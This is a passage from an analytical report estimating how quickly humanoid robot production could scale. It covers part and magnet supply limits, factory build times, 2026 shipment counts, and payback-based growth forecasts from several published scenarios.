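Denain and Rivière use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 times, taken from the most comparable cases. For arms, drones and wheeled robots, this gives doubling times of 10 to 16 months. For humanoids, they assume that growth slows to one doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, when factories would be building about 200,000 a year. If the shock came then and lasted three years, output would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

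The top of that range is hard to believe. Going from 200,000 to 30 million in three years means multiplying output by 5.3 every year, faster than any case in the table. Reaching 10 million means multiplying it by 3.7 every year, and American tank makers grew faster than that. But wartime governments could order car factories to build tanks, and robot makers may not get that kind of help. On the other hand, a machine that could replace a large share of manual workers might attract far more money than any of these products did.

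Ukraine's drone production shows that some products hardly need factories. Small workshops started the build-up, and production passed 2 million drones a year. A humanoid has far more precision parts than a small drone, so its need for factories is closer to a tank's.

### Building the factories

Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. Denain and Rivière treat it as one of the best guides to how quickly a humanoid factory could be built, because assembling a car is mechanically similar to assembling a humanoid. Their estimate of 6 to 9 months for a new Chinese factory is a best case, and 10 to 12 months is more usual. A new factory takes Western companies two years, but they can save time by converting a car plant, which takes 6 to 10 months. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert its Louisville plant to electric vehicles.

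The wait for new factories slows growth mostly at the start. Until they open, output can't grow much faster than it already was, but after that companies can open new lines continuously.

The factory space needed is large but not extraordinary. Agility's RoboFab, which makes the Digit robot, has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume that it could actually make 60% of that, or about 0.09 humanoids per square foot, close to a car plant's 0.1 vehicles per square foot. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories on the scale of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers and running them 40,000 to 120,000, fewer than large carmakers employ.

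Agility's RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. At that rate, making 10 million robots would take 13 to 42 times as much floor space as estimated, because the estimate assumes a production target that Agility is far from meeting. The comparison with car plants is more reassuring, since a car is much bigger than a humanoid.

### Reducers and other scarce parts

A factory also needs parts. For each part, Denain and Rivière divided the number made worldwide each year by the number in one humanoid. For example, the world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and their humanoid uses six, so there are enough for about 500,000 robots a year.

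| Part | Humanoids a year that current output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution position sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2,500,000 each |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

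Battery supply is far from limiting robot production. Factories make about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, and 10 million humanoids with 2-kilowatt-hour packs would use about 1% of that. Cameras, bearings and wiring are similarly plentiful.

The ceilings assume that every part goes to humanoids, but factory arms need reducers too, so the real ceilings are lower. If half of the 570,000 arms built each year have three cycloidal reducers each, they use about 850,000 of the 2 million the world makes. At four per robot, the rest would be enough for fewer than 300,000 humanoids.

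Complicated hands would lower the ceiling further. Denain and Rivière's humanoid has 22 reducers and fairly simple hands. They say Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators per hand, although the tracker cited earlier lists 50 across both hands. If each actuator needed a reducer, even the lower figure would raise the number of reducers per robot from 22 to 72. Finger reducers are also much smaller than the ones existing suppliers make, so their factories might not be able to switch to them. But warehouse and light factory work, which will probably drive early demand, doesn't need such hands.

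Other analysts disagree about which part is scarcest. VerWey cites financial analysts who think reducers are not the bottleneck and only planetary roller screws, touch sensors and some torque sensors are still hard to mass-produce. Public data on these parts is poor, and Denain and Rivière say their own production figures are probably too low. Most of the ceilings for precision parts lie between 500,000 and 2.5 million, so the disagreement matters less than it seems. If the supply of reducers doubled, sensors and screws would still limit production, so half a dozen small industries would have to expand together for robot production to grow quickly.

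Reducers should be much easier to scale up than computer chips. Manufacturers cut them to micrometre tolerances, a thousand times coarser than the nanometre tolerances of chipmaking, and don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are investing heavily and accepting low profits to take business from Japanese firms, and they work close to the companies that assemble the robots. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without a shock. After a shock, they think it could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

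VerWey is less optimistic about suppliers in general. Each robot company designs its own joints, so suppliers make small batches of many different parts and earn too little to expand. A surge in demand would let them earn enough, because desperate buyers pay more, but it would not by itself make robot companies agree on standard parts.

### Magnets

Most robot motors use permanent magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. The magnets in one joint motor weigh very roughly 30 to 150 grams, so a humanoid with 28 joints needs about 1 to 4 kilograms, about as much as an electric car uses. The world makes around 250,000 tonnes of these magnets a year. At 3 kilograms each, 500,000 humanoids would use 0.6% of that output and 10 million would use 12%. That is noticeable new demand, but magnet makers could meet it over several years.

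Magnet supply is a difficulty because China mines most of the world's rare earths, the group of metals that includes neodymium, and refines more than 90%, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each shipment of seven of these metals. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength when hot, which is useful in a robot's knees and hips. In April 2025, Musk told investors that the controls had affected Optimus and that China wanted assurance that the magnets were not for military use.

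China announced much broader controls in October 2025, covering five more rare earths, some battery and graphite materials, and products that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths. It paused them a month later, after Presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 China extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licences are still in force. Trump and Xi met again in September 2026 but made no progress on mineral exports, according to Fulco's *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*.

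The export controls on magnets probably affect where companies build robots more than how many they build. Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). They don't need an export licence to buy magnets at home. American and European makers do depend on those licences, and their factories also take longer to build. If production had to scale up outside China, it would therefore take longer than in Denain and Rivière's best case.

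Western makers have some ways around this. Neodymium itself is on neither list, so a company that kept its motors cool could use magnets without dysprosium or terbium, though it would still depend on Chinese refining. Companies could also avoid rare earths altogether by using induction motors, which create the magnetic field with a current in the rotor, or reluctance motors, which use a specially shaped steel rotor. Some electric cars already have magnet-free motors.

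Magnet-free motors suit robots less well because they usually produce less torque for the same weight and heat. In the earlier example, a bent knee with a 9:1 gear and a motor constant of 0.6 wasted 123 watts. If a magnet-free motor of the same weight had a constant of 0.4, the knee would waste 278 watts. A magnet-free motor would have to be about 60% heavier to match the original. The extra weight is a serious problem in a leg, but a small one in a factory arm that is bolted to the floor and powered by cable. Losing access to magnets would therefore make Western humanoids worse, but it wouldn't stop production of fixed robots.

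### The range for 2030

Denain and Rivière consider both factories and parts in their forecast for the end of 2030, which assumes that the demand shock comes at the end of 2027. Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving only about two years of full-speed production.

| Humanoids a year, end of 2030 | Their judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | plausible if reducer output grows very fast and new factories open on time |
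| Above 15 million | only if things go unusually well, probably with simple hands |

Production of four-legged robots is expected to reach 8 to 15 million a year, because they need fewer small precision reducers than humanoids. Drone production could reach 100 to 200 million a year without hitting hard limits. If AI could do physical work with many kinds of machine, the humanoid figures alone would understate how much robot capacity the world could add.

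The forecast mostly leaves out two things that would speed up production. One is robots building robots, which Denain and Rivière expect to matter only after the first few waves of production. The other is superhuman AI, which might design simpler reducers or run factories better than people do. The forecasting question assumes AI at least as good as people at thinking, so for that question the forecast's figures are closer to a lower estimate. The forecast also leaves out some things that would slow production, because the shock assumes that robots already work well enough for everyone to want one. For example, if robot hands wore out in weeks, making replacements would use up factory capacity.

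### What happened in 2026

Shipments in 2026 are an early test of the starting point. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times Denain and Rivière's figure for 2025. Shipments would then be doubling in a little under seven months, slightly slower than the recent trend but faster than the nine-month doubling time they assume by the end of 2027.

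Other counts for the first half of the year vary widely. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives the lowest, from the firm Smart Analytics Global. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) and IDC, as reported by Koetsier, give somewhat higher counts. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a count from an alliance of Chinese companies. The highest is from an industry group led by Zhang Feng, reported in 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

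| Who counted | AgiBot | Unitree | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 5,300 | over 22,000 |
| IDC | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,400 | nearly 25,000 |
| Chinese company alliance | not stated | not stated | not stated | over 30,000, Chinese makers only |
| Zhang Feng's group | not stated | not stated | not stated | over 40,000, China only |

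Sources disagree partly because they count different events. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sales, because some customers had not yet accepted theirs. Tesla keeps most of its robots for its own use, so they may be counted as produced but not as shipped. Reports can also confuse shipments by China with purchases by Chinese customers. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) says that China shipped more than 19,000 robots, but Koetsier's summary shows that 78% was the share bought by Chinese customers.

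These differences are too small to explain a twofold gap. Counting robots built instead of sold would raise Unitree's 2025 figure by only 10%. The three research firms differ mostly over the smaller makers, and the Chinese industry group probably includes many more of them, or machines that others don't count as humanoids. AgiBot cites Counterpoint's 9,700. Even with Counterpoint's higher figure for Unitree, the industry group's total would leave more than 23,000 robots for everyone else, over four times as many as Counterpoint found. 廖 notes that the group did not disclose its method, and an industry body benefits from a large number. Counterpoint and IDC are better guides, and the growth within one firm's count is more reliable than any firm's total.

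The counts for 2025 vary less. Omdia's is the lowest at 13,000, as reported in Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). Epoch AI's is 16,000 and IDC's is about 18,000. The highest, about 20,000, is from the alliance of Chinese companies, which counted only Chinese makers.

### Who is buying

Few of these robots do factory work. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half went to entertainment, research and centres that record training data. Another 19% guided or served visitors, 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Factories and warehouses together therefore took about 4,000 robots.

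According to IDC, laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres accounted for 69%, down from 83.8% a year earlier. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%. The two figures seem to conflict, probably because Smart Analytics Global counts as commercial some of the performances and rentals that Counterpoint counts as entertainment.

Shops, theme parks and public transport drove the growth in the third quarter, according to Infox.ru. AgiBot may have close to 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks in China by the end of the year. Counterpoint says factory and warehouse use is still mostly experimental but expects it to grow more noticeably in the first half of 2027.

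This supports Denain and Rivière's caution about the six-month trend. Theme parks and university laboratories can buy tens of thousands of robots, but not millions. To keep doubling production, makers will soon need customers who want robots for labour.

Forecasters have nevertheless been raising their estimates. Morgan Stanley increased its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000 humanoids (Liao, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, 2026). In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and by September the firm expected more than 750,000. Going from 50,000 in 2026 to 750,000 in 2030 would mean doubling about once a year.

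### From 50,000 to 10 million

Growing from 50,000 humanoids a year to 10 million is a 200-fold increase, or 7.6 doublings, so how long it takes depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time to reach 10 million a year | Humanoids built by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Humanoids, 2022–2025 | 3.8 years | about 13 million |
| 10 months | Mature robots after a shock, fast end | 6.4 years | about 18 million |
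| 16 months | Mature robots after a shock, slow end | 10.2 years | about 25 million |

At these rates, counting from the end of 2026, output would reach 10 million robots in about late 2030, 2033 and 2037. Slower growth would leave more robots in the world at that point because factories would have had more years to build them, although many of the older ones would have worn out.

Counterpoint's third-quarter figure is equivalent to 64,000 humanoids a year. Reaching Denain and Rivière's "clearly achievable" 1.5 to 3 million by the end of 2030 would require production to double every 9 to 12 months. Reaching 1.5 million requires growth only slightly faster than in IDC's forecast, which assumes no shock. Reaching 5 to 10 million requires a doubling every seven or eight months for more than four years, which is almost as fast as the industry has grown from a tiny base. At a six-month doubling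 time, demand would pass today's reducer ceiling of 500,000 humanoids a year in about 18 months, leaving suppliers little time to expand.

Ten million robots would still be few compared with the number of people who do physical work, which Denain and Rivière put in the billions. Working 20 hours a day at human speed, the robots would do the work of 25 million people on eight-hour shifts. That is a little over 1% of 2 billion workers, or 0.6% if the robots work at half speed.

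The number of working robots would keep rising after that, even if production stopped growing. If each one lasted three years, factories making 10 million a year could keep 30 million at work, which at full speed would equal 75 million people. At half speed, robots would have to number 1.6 billion to do the work of 2 billion people, and with a three-year life, more than 500 million would need replacing every year. Vehicle makers currently build about 90 million cars, vans and trucks a year. Growing from 10 million robots a year to more than 500 million would take almost six doublings, or nearly five years if production doubled every ten months. Factories would need to make fewer robots if each lasted longer or if simpler machines did the jobs that don't need legs or hands.

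## What do forecasts of rapid physical deployment assume?

If robot production doubled every ten months, factories would need more than a decade to build enough robots for all the world's manual work. Forecasters who expect faster change usually add a feedback loop, in which robots and AI build the factories that make more robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar give the fullest version of this argument in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*. They call it a rough research note and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

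Davidson and Hadshar think the industrial explosion will start only after AI has begun to speed up its own development, and will at first go more slowly than AI progress. Physical tasks are more varied than office work, data on them is expensive to collect, and companies can't copy robots the way they copy software. The argument for fast deployment therefore already includes a hardware delay, and people dispute how long it will be.

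### Workers directed by AI

In the first stage, people still do the physical work while AI advises them in real time on how to do it, using cameras and microphones on phones or other devices they wear. AI also redesigns production processes and coordinates projects across many sites. Since this requires no new robots, it could begin while robot hardware is still poor.

Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains to estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, so good instruction might double output per worker. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better management might triple output. The manual workforce might double if office workers who lost their jobs to AI took up manual work. The product is 12, which they round down to ten.

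This is probably too high. The best firms partly owe their lead to better workers, so the first two gains overlap. They also have better machines, which AI can't supply by giving advice. Doubling the manual workforce looks hard in poorer countries, where most people already do physical work. With the lowest figures for workers and firms (1.5 and 1.7) and no new workers, output would rise to about 2.5 times its current level.

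A better-run gear factory keeps its machine tools busy for more of the day, which would ease the shortage of reducers before anyone built a new plant.

### Robot factories and what comes after

People can only work so efficiently, so further growth requires robots. In the second stage, robots gradually take over physical work until they can do all of it, including making more robots. A network of factories can reproduce as a whole by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot has to copy itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoids because most existing equipment suits human operators, but designers would later drop the human form.

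The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things at a very small scale. Davidson and Hadshar include it because small things generally reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacterial populations double in hours, while rat populations take about six weeks in good conditions.

### How Forethought gets to one year

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of factory robots took about six years. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought estimate, using two methods, that with today's physical technology and plentiful AI, the number of self-reproducing robots could double in roughly one year.

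One way to estimate how quickly factories could reproduce themselves is to compare their yearly output with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value, meaning their output minus what they bought from others, using buildings and equipment worth $5.4 trillion. (The note misprints both figures as billions.) If all this added value took the form of new buildings and equipment, manufacturers would reproduce what they own in about 2.1 years (5.4 ÷ 2.6).

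Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure, which leaves out the cost of labour, very roughly half of all costs. They think the gain from running factories day and night would outweigh that omission. Better management by AI might cut the time by a further factor of two to four, which brings their estimate to a year or less.

Before those adjustments, the 2.1-year doubling time needs two corrections that nearly cancel out. New factories would start producing before the whole stock had doubled, which shortens the time to about 1.4 years. If a tenth of the equipment also wore out each year, the time would rise to 1.8 years. A more serious problem is that the $5.4 trillion leaves out the power stations, mines and railways that manufacturers depend on, which would also have to grow.

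Another way to estimate how fast robots could be deployed is to calculate how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot would do six times as much work, because it would work three shifts a day and AI would make it twice as productive as an average worker. It would then do $240,000 worth of work a year and repay a $100,000 price in five months.

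They consider a five-month payback too short because it leaves out the cost of new factories. A robot's price normally includes a small share of the factory's cost, which the owner might spread over ten years. If the fleet doubles every year, its new factories have to be paid for within that year, so the share is ten times as large. Suppose the share is normally $20,000 of the $100,000 price. It would rise to $200,000, bringing the total to $280,000, which takes 14 months to repay at $20,000 a month.

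Companies would also pay far more to build factories in weeks instead of the usual one to two years, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, guessing that human planning and engineering make up half the cost of a robot and that AI would do this work almost for free. They put less weight on this method than on the factory ratio.

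The forecast's headline figure of one year is less firm than it looks, since its appendix puts doubling times at first "on the order of a few years". The forecast is also optimistic about robots' speed and pessimistic about their cost. It assumes they work twice as fast as people, but robots today are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. It also assumes a robot costs $100,000, far more than the $9,000 or so that Unitree spends on making its average humanoid, although that robot is small.

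A more modest robot pays for itself almost as quickly. Suppose it costs $30,000 and works 20 hours a day at half of human speed. It does the work of about 1.8 people, worth $73,000 a year at the same wage. If repairs, electricity and supervision cost $2.10 an hour, as in the earlier cost example, the robot earns back its price in a little over six months. A robot can therefore pay for itself quickly without being superhuman, as long as it lasts longer than six months.

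### When robots wear out too soon

Forethought's payback calculation has no service life in it. A simple formula shows how much that could matter. Suppose owners spend everything their robots earn on buying more robots. If the payback time is five months, every five robots buy one new robot a month. Some of the existing robots wear out in the meantime, so:

monthly growth rate = 1 ÷ payback time − 1 ÷ service life

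doubling time = 0.693 ÷ monthly growth rate

Both times are in months, and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The formula is only an illustration. It leaves out the cost of factories and assumes that robots wear out at a steady rate and that each new robot starts work as soon as its owner can pay for it.

| Payback time | Service life | Monthly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 60 months | 18.3% | 3.8 months |
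| 5 months | 12 months | 11.7% | 5.9 months |
| 12 months | 36 months | 5.6% | 12.5 months |
| 12 months | 18 months | 2.8% | 25 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 0% | never |
| 30 months | 60 months | 1.7% | 42 months |
| 30 months | 24 months | −0.8% | the fleet shrinks |

A $100,000 robot that earns $40,000 a year, the pay of one worker, takes 30 months to pay for itself. If it wears out after 24 months, it has earned $80,000, so a fleet of them can't earn enough to replace itself.

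Service life has little effect on the doubling time when the payback time is very short. If payback takes five months, cutting the service life from five years to one lengthens the doubling time by only two months. If payback takes 12 months, cutting the service life from 36 months to 18 makes the doubling time twice as long.

Hands that wear out quickly could prevent growth altogether. If a pair lasted only six weeks, as LatePost reported of Tesla's earlier ones, the $30,000 robot in the example would earn about $6,600 after running costs before it needed a new pair. That is little more than half the pair's cost. Simple grippers would avoid this problem.

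### Growth of a whole economy

Binder calculated how fast an automated economy could grow without guessing what a robot earns. Input-output tables, which the US government compiles, record what each industry buys from every other. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy described in this way could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Binder applied his method to the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and assumed that machines could do all the work.

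In Binder's results, output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. The present economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories today would be pointless because nobody could staff them. If an automated economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

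This calculation includes the power stations and mines that Forethought's ratio leaves out, so it is better evidence. But it isn't independent confirmation, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest the ratio method.

Binder's example robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. At ten times the price, it would take 14 months, which is still far less than the 12 years assumed for a factory robot. This fast payback helps explain the earlier result that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow such an economy, which seems to conflict with the table above.

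Nobody has yet shown that humanoids have that large a margin. If a robot lasted only the 1,250 hours that Figure's ran at BMW and worked at half of human speed, it would do $18,750 worth of work at $30 an hour, well below its $30,000 price.

The one-year doubling also applies only to an economy that machines already run. When Binder modelled the transition from today's economy, growth was slower at first. In the model, investors compete for machine tools and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods rise and factories may hire more people for a while. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production still grows from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Denain and Rivière consider a slower rise plausible, to 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

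Binder thinks raw materials would slow growth but not stop it. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large increases in mining costs would have little effect. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years to double at today's production costs.

### What robots add to robot-making

Using robots to build other robots would help less than it might seem, because the factories would need few workers. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 to 120,000 workers could make 10 million humanoids a year, or roughly 80 to 250 robots per worker. Replacing these workers would also save little money, since labour is only 8% of Unitree's production costs.

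The larger gains are further up the supply chain. Materials make up 82% of Unitree's costs, and much of that pays for work in gear shops, steel mills and mines. A robot that can only assemble finished parts would leave nearly all of that cost unchanged. The fast forecasts therefore depend on robots that can cut gears, repair machine tools and pour concrete, which is harder than replacing people on an assembly line.

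Binder argues that automation doesn't have to be complete. If people still had to do one task in every 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is reasonable if people can learn the remaining task quickly, but less so if it takes years to learn, as repairing precision machinery does, although AI instruction might shorten the training.

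### How growth could speed up

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shrink as robots become cheaper to make, because a robot that costs half as much to build pays for itself in half the time. They guess that the growth rate will double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. The next table shows how much this guess affects the result, starting from 100,000 robots and a doubling time of one year.

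| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Time to reach 100 million robots |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years |
| growth never speeds up | 10 years |

Unitree's accounts imply that its costs halve after about 5 to 10 doublings, which is at or beyond the slow end of Forethought's range. Factories, machine tools and power stations would also have to get cheaper, and Davidson and Hadshar call this a large uncertainty. If one of these stayed expensive, it could hold back all the others.

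Some forecasts of rapid deployment assume that doubling times for robots will eventually fall to days or weeks, partly because fruit fly populations can double in days. They also include a calculation that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots using 100 watts each, about as much as a human body. Today's humanoids use five to ten times as much power, but this would remove only two or three of about 30 doublings.

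Some readers of the note thought even this was too slow. One proposed that a superintelligent AI could skip metal robots and design tiny creatures that bred like fruit flies and later merged into large working animals, much as a caterpillar rebuilds itself into a butterfly. If a thousand of them, weighing a gram in total, doubled every two days, they would weigh as much as 10 billion 100-kilogram robots after about 100 days.

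A co-author of the note replied that there is no obvious example of metamorphosis combining millions of separate animals into one. Larger and more complex animals also reproduce more slowly, and it is unclear how these creatures would take instructions. Another reader argued that designing them would require such deep understanding of biology that an AI capable of it would already have transformed the world in other ways. The co-author did accept that AI might skip the robot stage and go straight to nanotechnology or small-scale biotechnology.

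The proposal would also require about two billion tonnes of feed, which is most of a year's world grain harvest, and half of it would be needed in the last two days of growth. This is because ten billion 100-kilogram creatures weigh a billion tonnes, and farmed insects need roughly two kilograms of feed for each kilogram they grow. However quickly the creatures breed, they still need farms, fuel or power stations to supply their growth. Machines also need an energy supply to multiply, since today's solar panels take very roughly a year to generate the energy used to make them.

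### Scenarios with dates

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is one of the fastest forecasts. In its main storyline, superintelligent AI manages a build-up of factories in special economic zones in America and China in 2028. The AI directs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, as in Forethought's first stage. By the end of that year, the zones make a million robots a month.

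Kokotajlo and colleagues base this on the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks, and assume that superintelligent managers could make the switch about five times faster. The zones' economy would double in about a year if they had to supply themselves, but they trade with the rest of the economy, so it grows faster.

The evidence given for the one-year doubling is that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant probably weighs well under a million tonnes and produces about 1.5 million tonnes of cars a year. The comparison is weak because the plant relies on suppliers for many of its parts, and a tonne of car is much easier to make than a tonne of machine tools. The argument is much simpler than Binder's, though the two reach a similar figure.

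A million robots a month is 12 million a year. Counterpoint's count for the third quarter of 2026 works out to 64,000 humanoids a year, so reaching 12 million by the end of 2028 would require production to double about every four months. The scenario also covers other kinds of robot, and including the 600,000 or so industrial robots that factories now install each year lengthens the required doubling time to about seven months. Even that would be hard to achieve mostly by building new factories, which takes at least six to nine months.

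The same group has since moved its dates back. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this delay but does not predict it. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy still roughly doubles every year during the delay, and only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo and colleagues evidently think the economy can double yearly without superintelligence, so their view of hardware is close to Binder's.

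*Android Dreams* (2025), which draws on its author's experience at Tesla's Optimus programme and the laundry-folding company Dyna, predicts a slower rollout, with AI-controlled robots producing half of the world's GDP by 2045. It expects companies to start by selling robot labour by the hour for narrow jobs such as sorting parcels and folding towels. By 2030 the leading company has just over 100,000 robots, and its growth is limited by the work of collecting training data and fitting robots into customers' operations. People are still on hand when robots get stuck or break down. Manufacturing becomes the main limit only after robots that can do almost any job arrive in the 2030s.

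The author expects robots to help build robots, but not to produce self-sustaining growth until about 2035 to 2040, because factory organisation, conventional machinery and raw materials will hold it back. The scenario's cost figures also help explain the slow start. Actuators make up 30 to 50% of a robot's cost, and human labour is about 60% of the cost of making an actuator, so automating all of that labour for free would cut the cost of a robot by 18 to 30%. Production would have to grow a great deal before costs fell much further.

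### What the sceptics expect

People who expect automation to take decades often think that slow factory construction holds back AI as well as robots. Their reasoning, as Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains it, is that AI progress depends on having more chips and new chip factories take years to build, so AI and automation limit each other's pace. Kokotajlo and colleagues reject the claim that progress depends on more chips, because they think smarter AI researchers can get more out of the same ones. If they are right, slow factory construction would delay robots but not the AI that designs and runs them.

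Brooks argues from experience that getting a product to work for many customers is far harder than satisfying the first few dozen. He notes that driverless taxis are still a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco, and that one dropped him at the wrong place despite more than 20 minutes on the line to customer support. Supply chains, installation and support all take effort that forecasts tend to leave out. AI with the capabilities assumed in the forecasting question could do much of the planning and support, so this objection applies more strongly to today's robots than to those in the scenarios. Lee makes a similar point about Waymo in the debate with Cotra. The company has working self-driving software but still needs years to build up its fleet and get permission to operate.

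Large long-term forecasts also assume fast growth. Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots* mocks Morgan Stanley's prediction of a billion humanoids in use by 2050 because it implies growth of 69% a year for 25 years, while smartphones grew 30 to 40% a year for nine years at their peak. The 69% figure is right only if the count starts at about 2,000 robots. Starting from the 50,000 to 100,000 that companies had probably built by late 2026, the prediction requires growth of about 50% a year, which is still faster than smartphones grew and would have to last much longer.

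Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from a prototype to mass deployment is closer to the fast forecasts than it seems. Starting from 100,000 robots, reaching 100 million in 10 years means doubling every 12 months, and reaching a billion in 20 years means doubling every 18 months. At Forethought's one-year doubling time, reaching 100 million would also take 10 years if growth never sped up. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when a good enough robot will exist and whether growth will accelerate after that.

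| Forecast | Price of a robot | Uptime and service life | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | about $100,000 | 24 hours a day, with no allowance for wear | doubles in about a year, then faster |
| Binder | about $30,000 | 24 hours a day, and some output replaces worn-out equipment | economy doubles in one to two years |
| *AI 2027* | lower than today | no figures | a million robots a month by the end of 2028 |
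| *Android Dreams* | falls 20% with each doubling of output | people deal with breakdowns | over 100,000 robots at one company by 2030, half of world GDP by 2045 |
| Denain and Rivière | low enough for almost unlimited demand | good enough for almost unlimited demand | 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030 |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | affordable | easy to repair | 100 million to a billion robots, 10 to 20 years after a prototype |

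Epoch AI and the forecasting platform Metaculus have opened a series of questions on robotics that will let people check some of these growth forecasts as results come in. Service life is harder to check because nobody in the table gives a number for it, but the payback formula suggests a minimum. For the $30,000 robot working at half of human speed, a one-year doubling time requires a service life of nearly ten months, or about 6,000 hours at 20 hours a day. That is almost five times as long as Figure's robots ran at BMW, and the cost of new factories would raise the minimum further.

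## Could more capable AI remove the hardware limits?

For the fast forecasts to hold, robots must last several times longer than Figure's robots ran at BMW. If AI could think as well as people, companies could put millions of AI engineers to work on such robots at once. The time saved would depend on how much of hardware research is thinking rather than waiting for parts to arrive and then running them until they break.

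### What AI already does for hardware research

Engineers usually improve a part by repeatedly designing, making and testing it. Simulation lets them reject most bad designs without making them. In 2025, Byungchul Kim, Daniela Rus and colleagues at MIT used a generative AI model to reshape the links of a small jumping robot. They generated hundreds of shapes, simulated them and 3D-printed the best. The printed robot jumped 41% higher than one the team had designed by hand. Redesigning the foot in the same way reduced falls on landing by 84%.

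Each new body also needs its own controller, because a robot may fall over if its controller was trained on a different leg. Vsim, a simulation company whose work is funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), says in ARIA's *Smarter Robot Bodies, one year on* that its platform cut the training for a task from hours to minutes. If training time fell from four hours to four minutes, one computer could try 360 bodies a day instead of six.

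Turning a drawing into a simulation can still be slow. In ARIA's *New material systems for HASEL actuators* (2025), Efi Psomopoulou of the University of Bristol explains that it took longer than expected for one robot finger. AI is getting better at such tasks. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes a car transmission that GPT-6 Astra modelled in ordinary design software, although a digital model doesn't show whether the gears would survive use.

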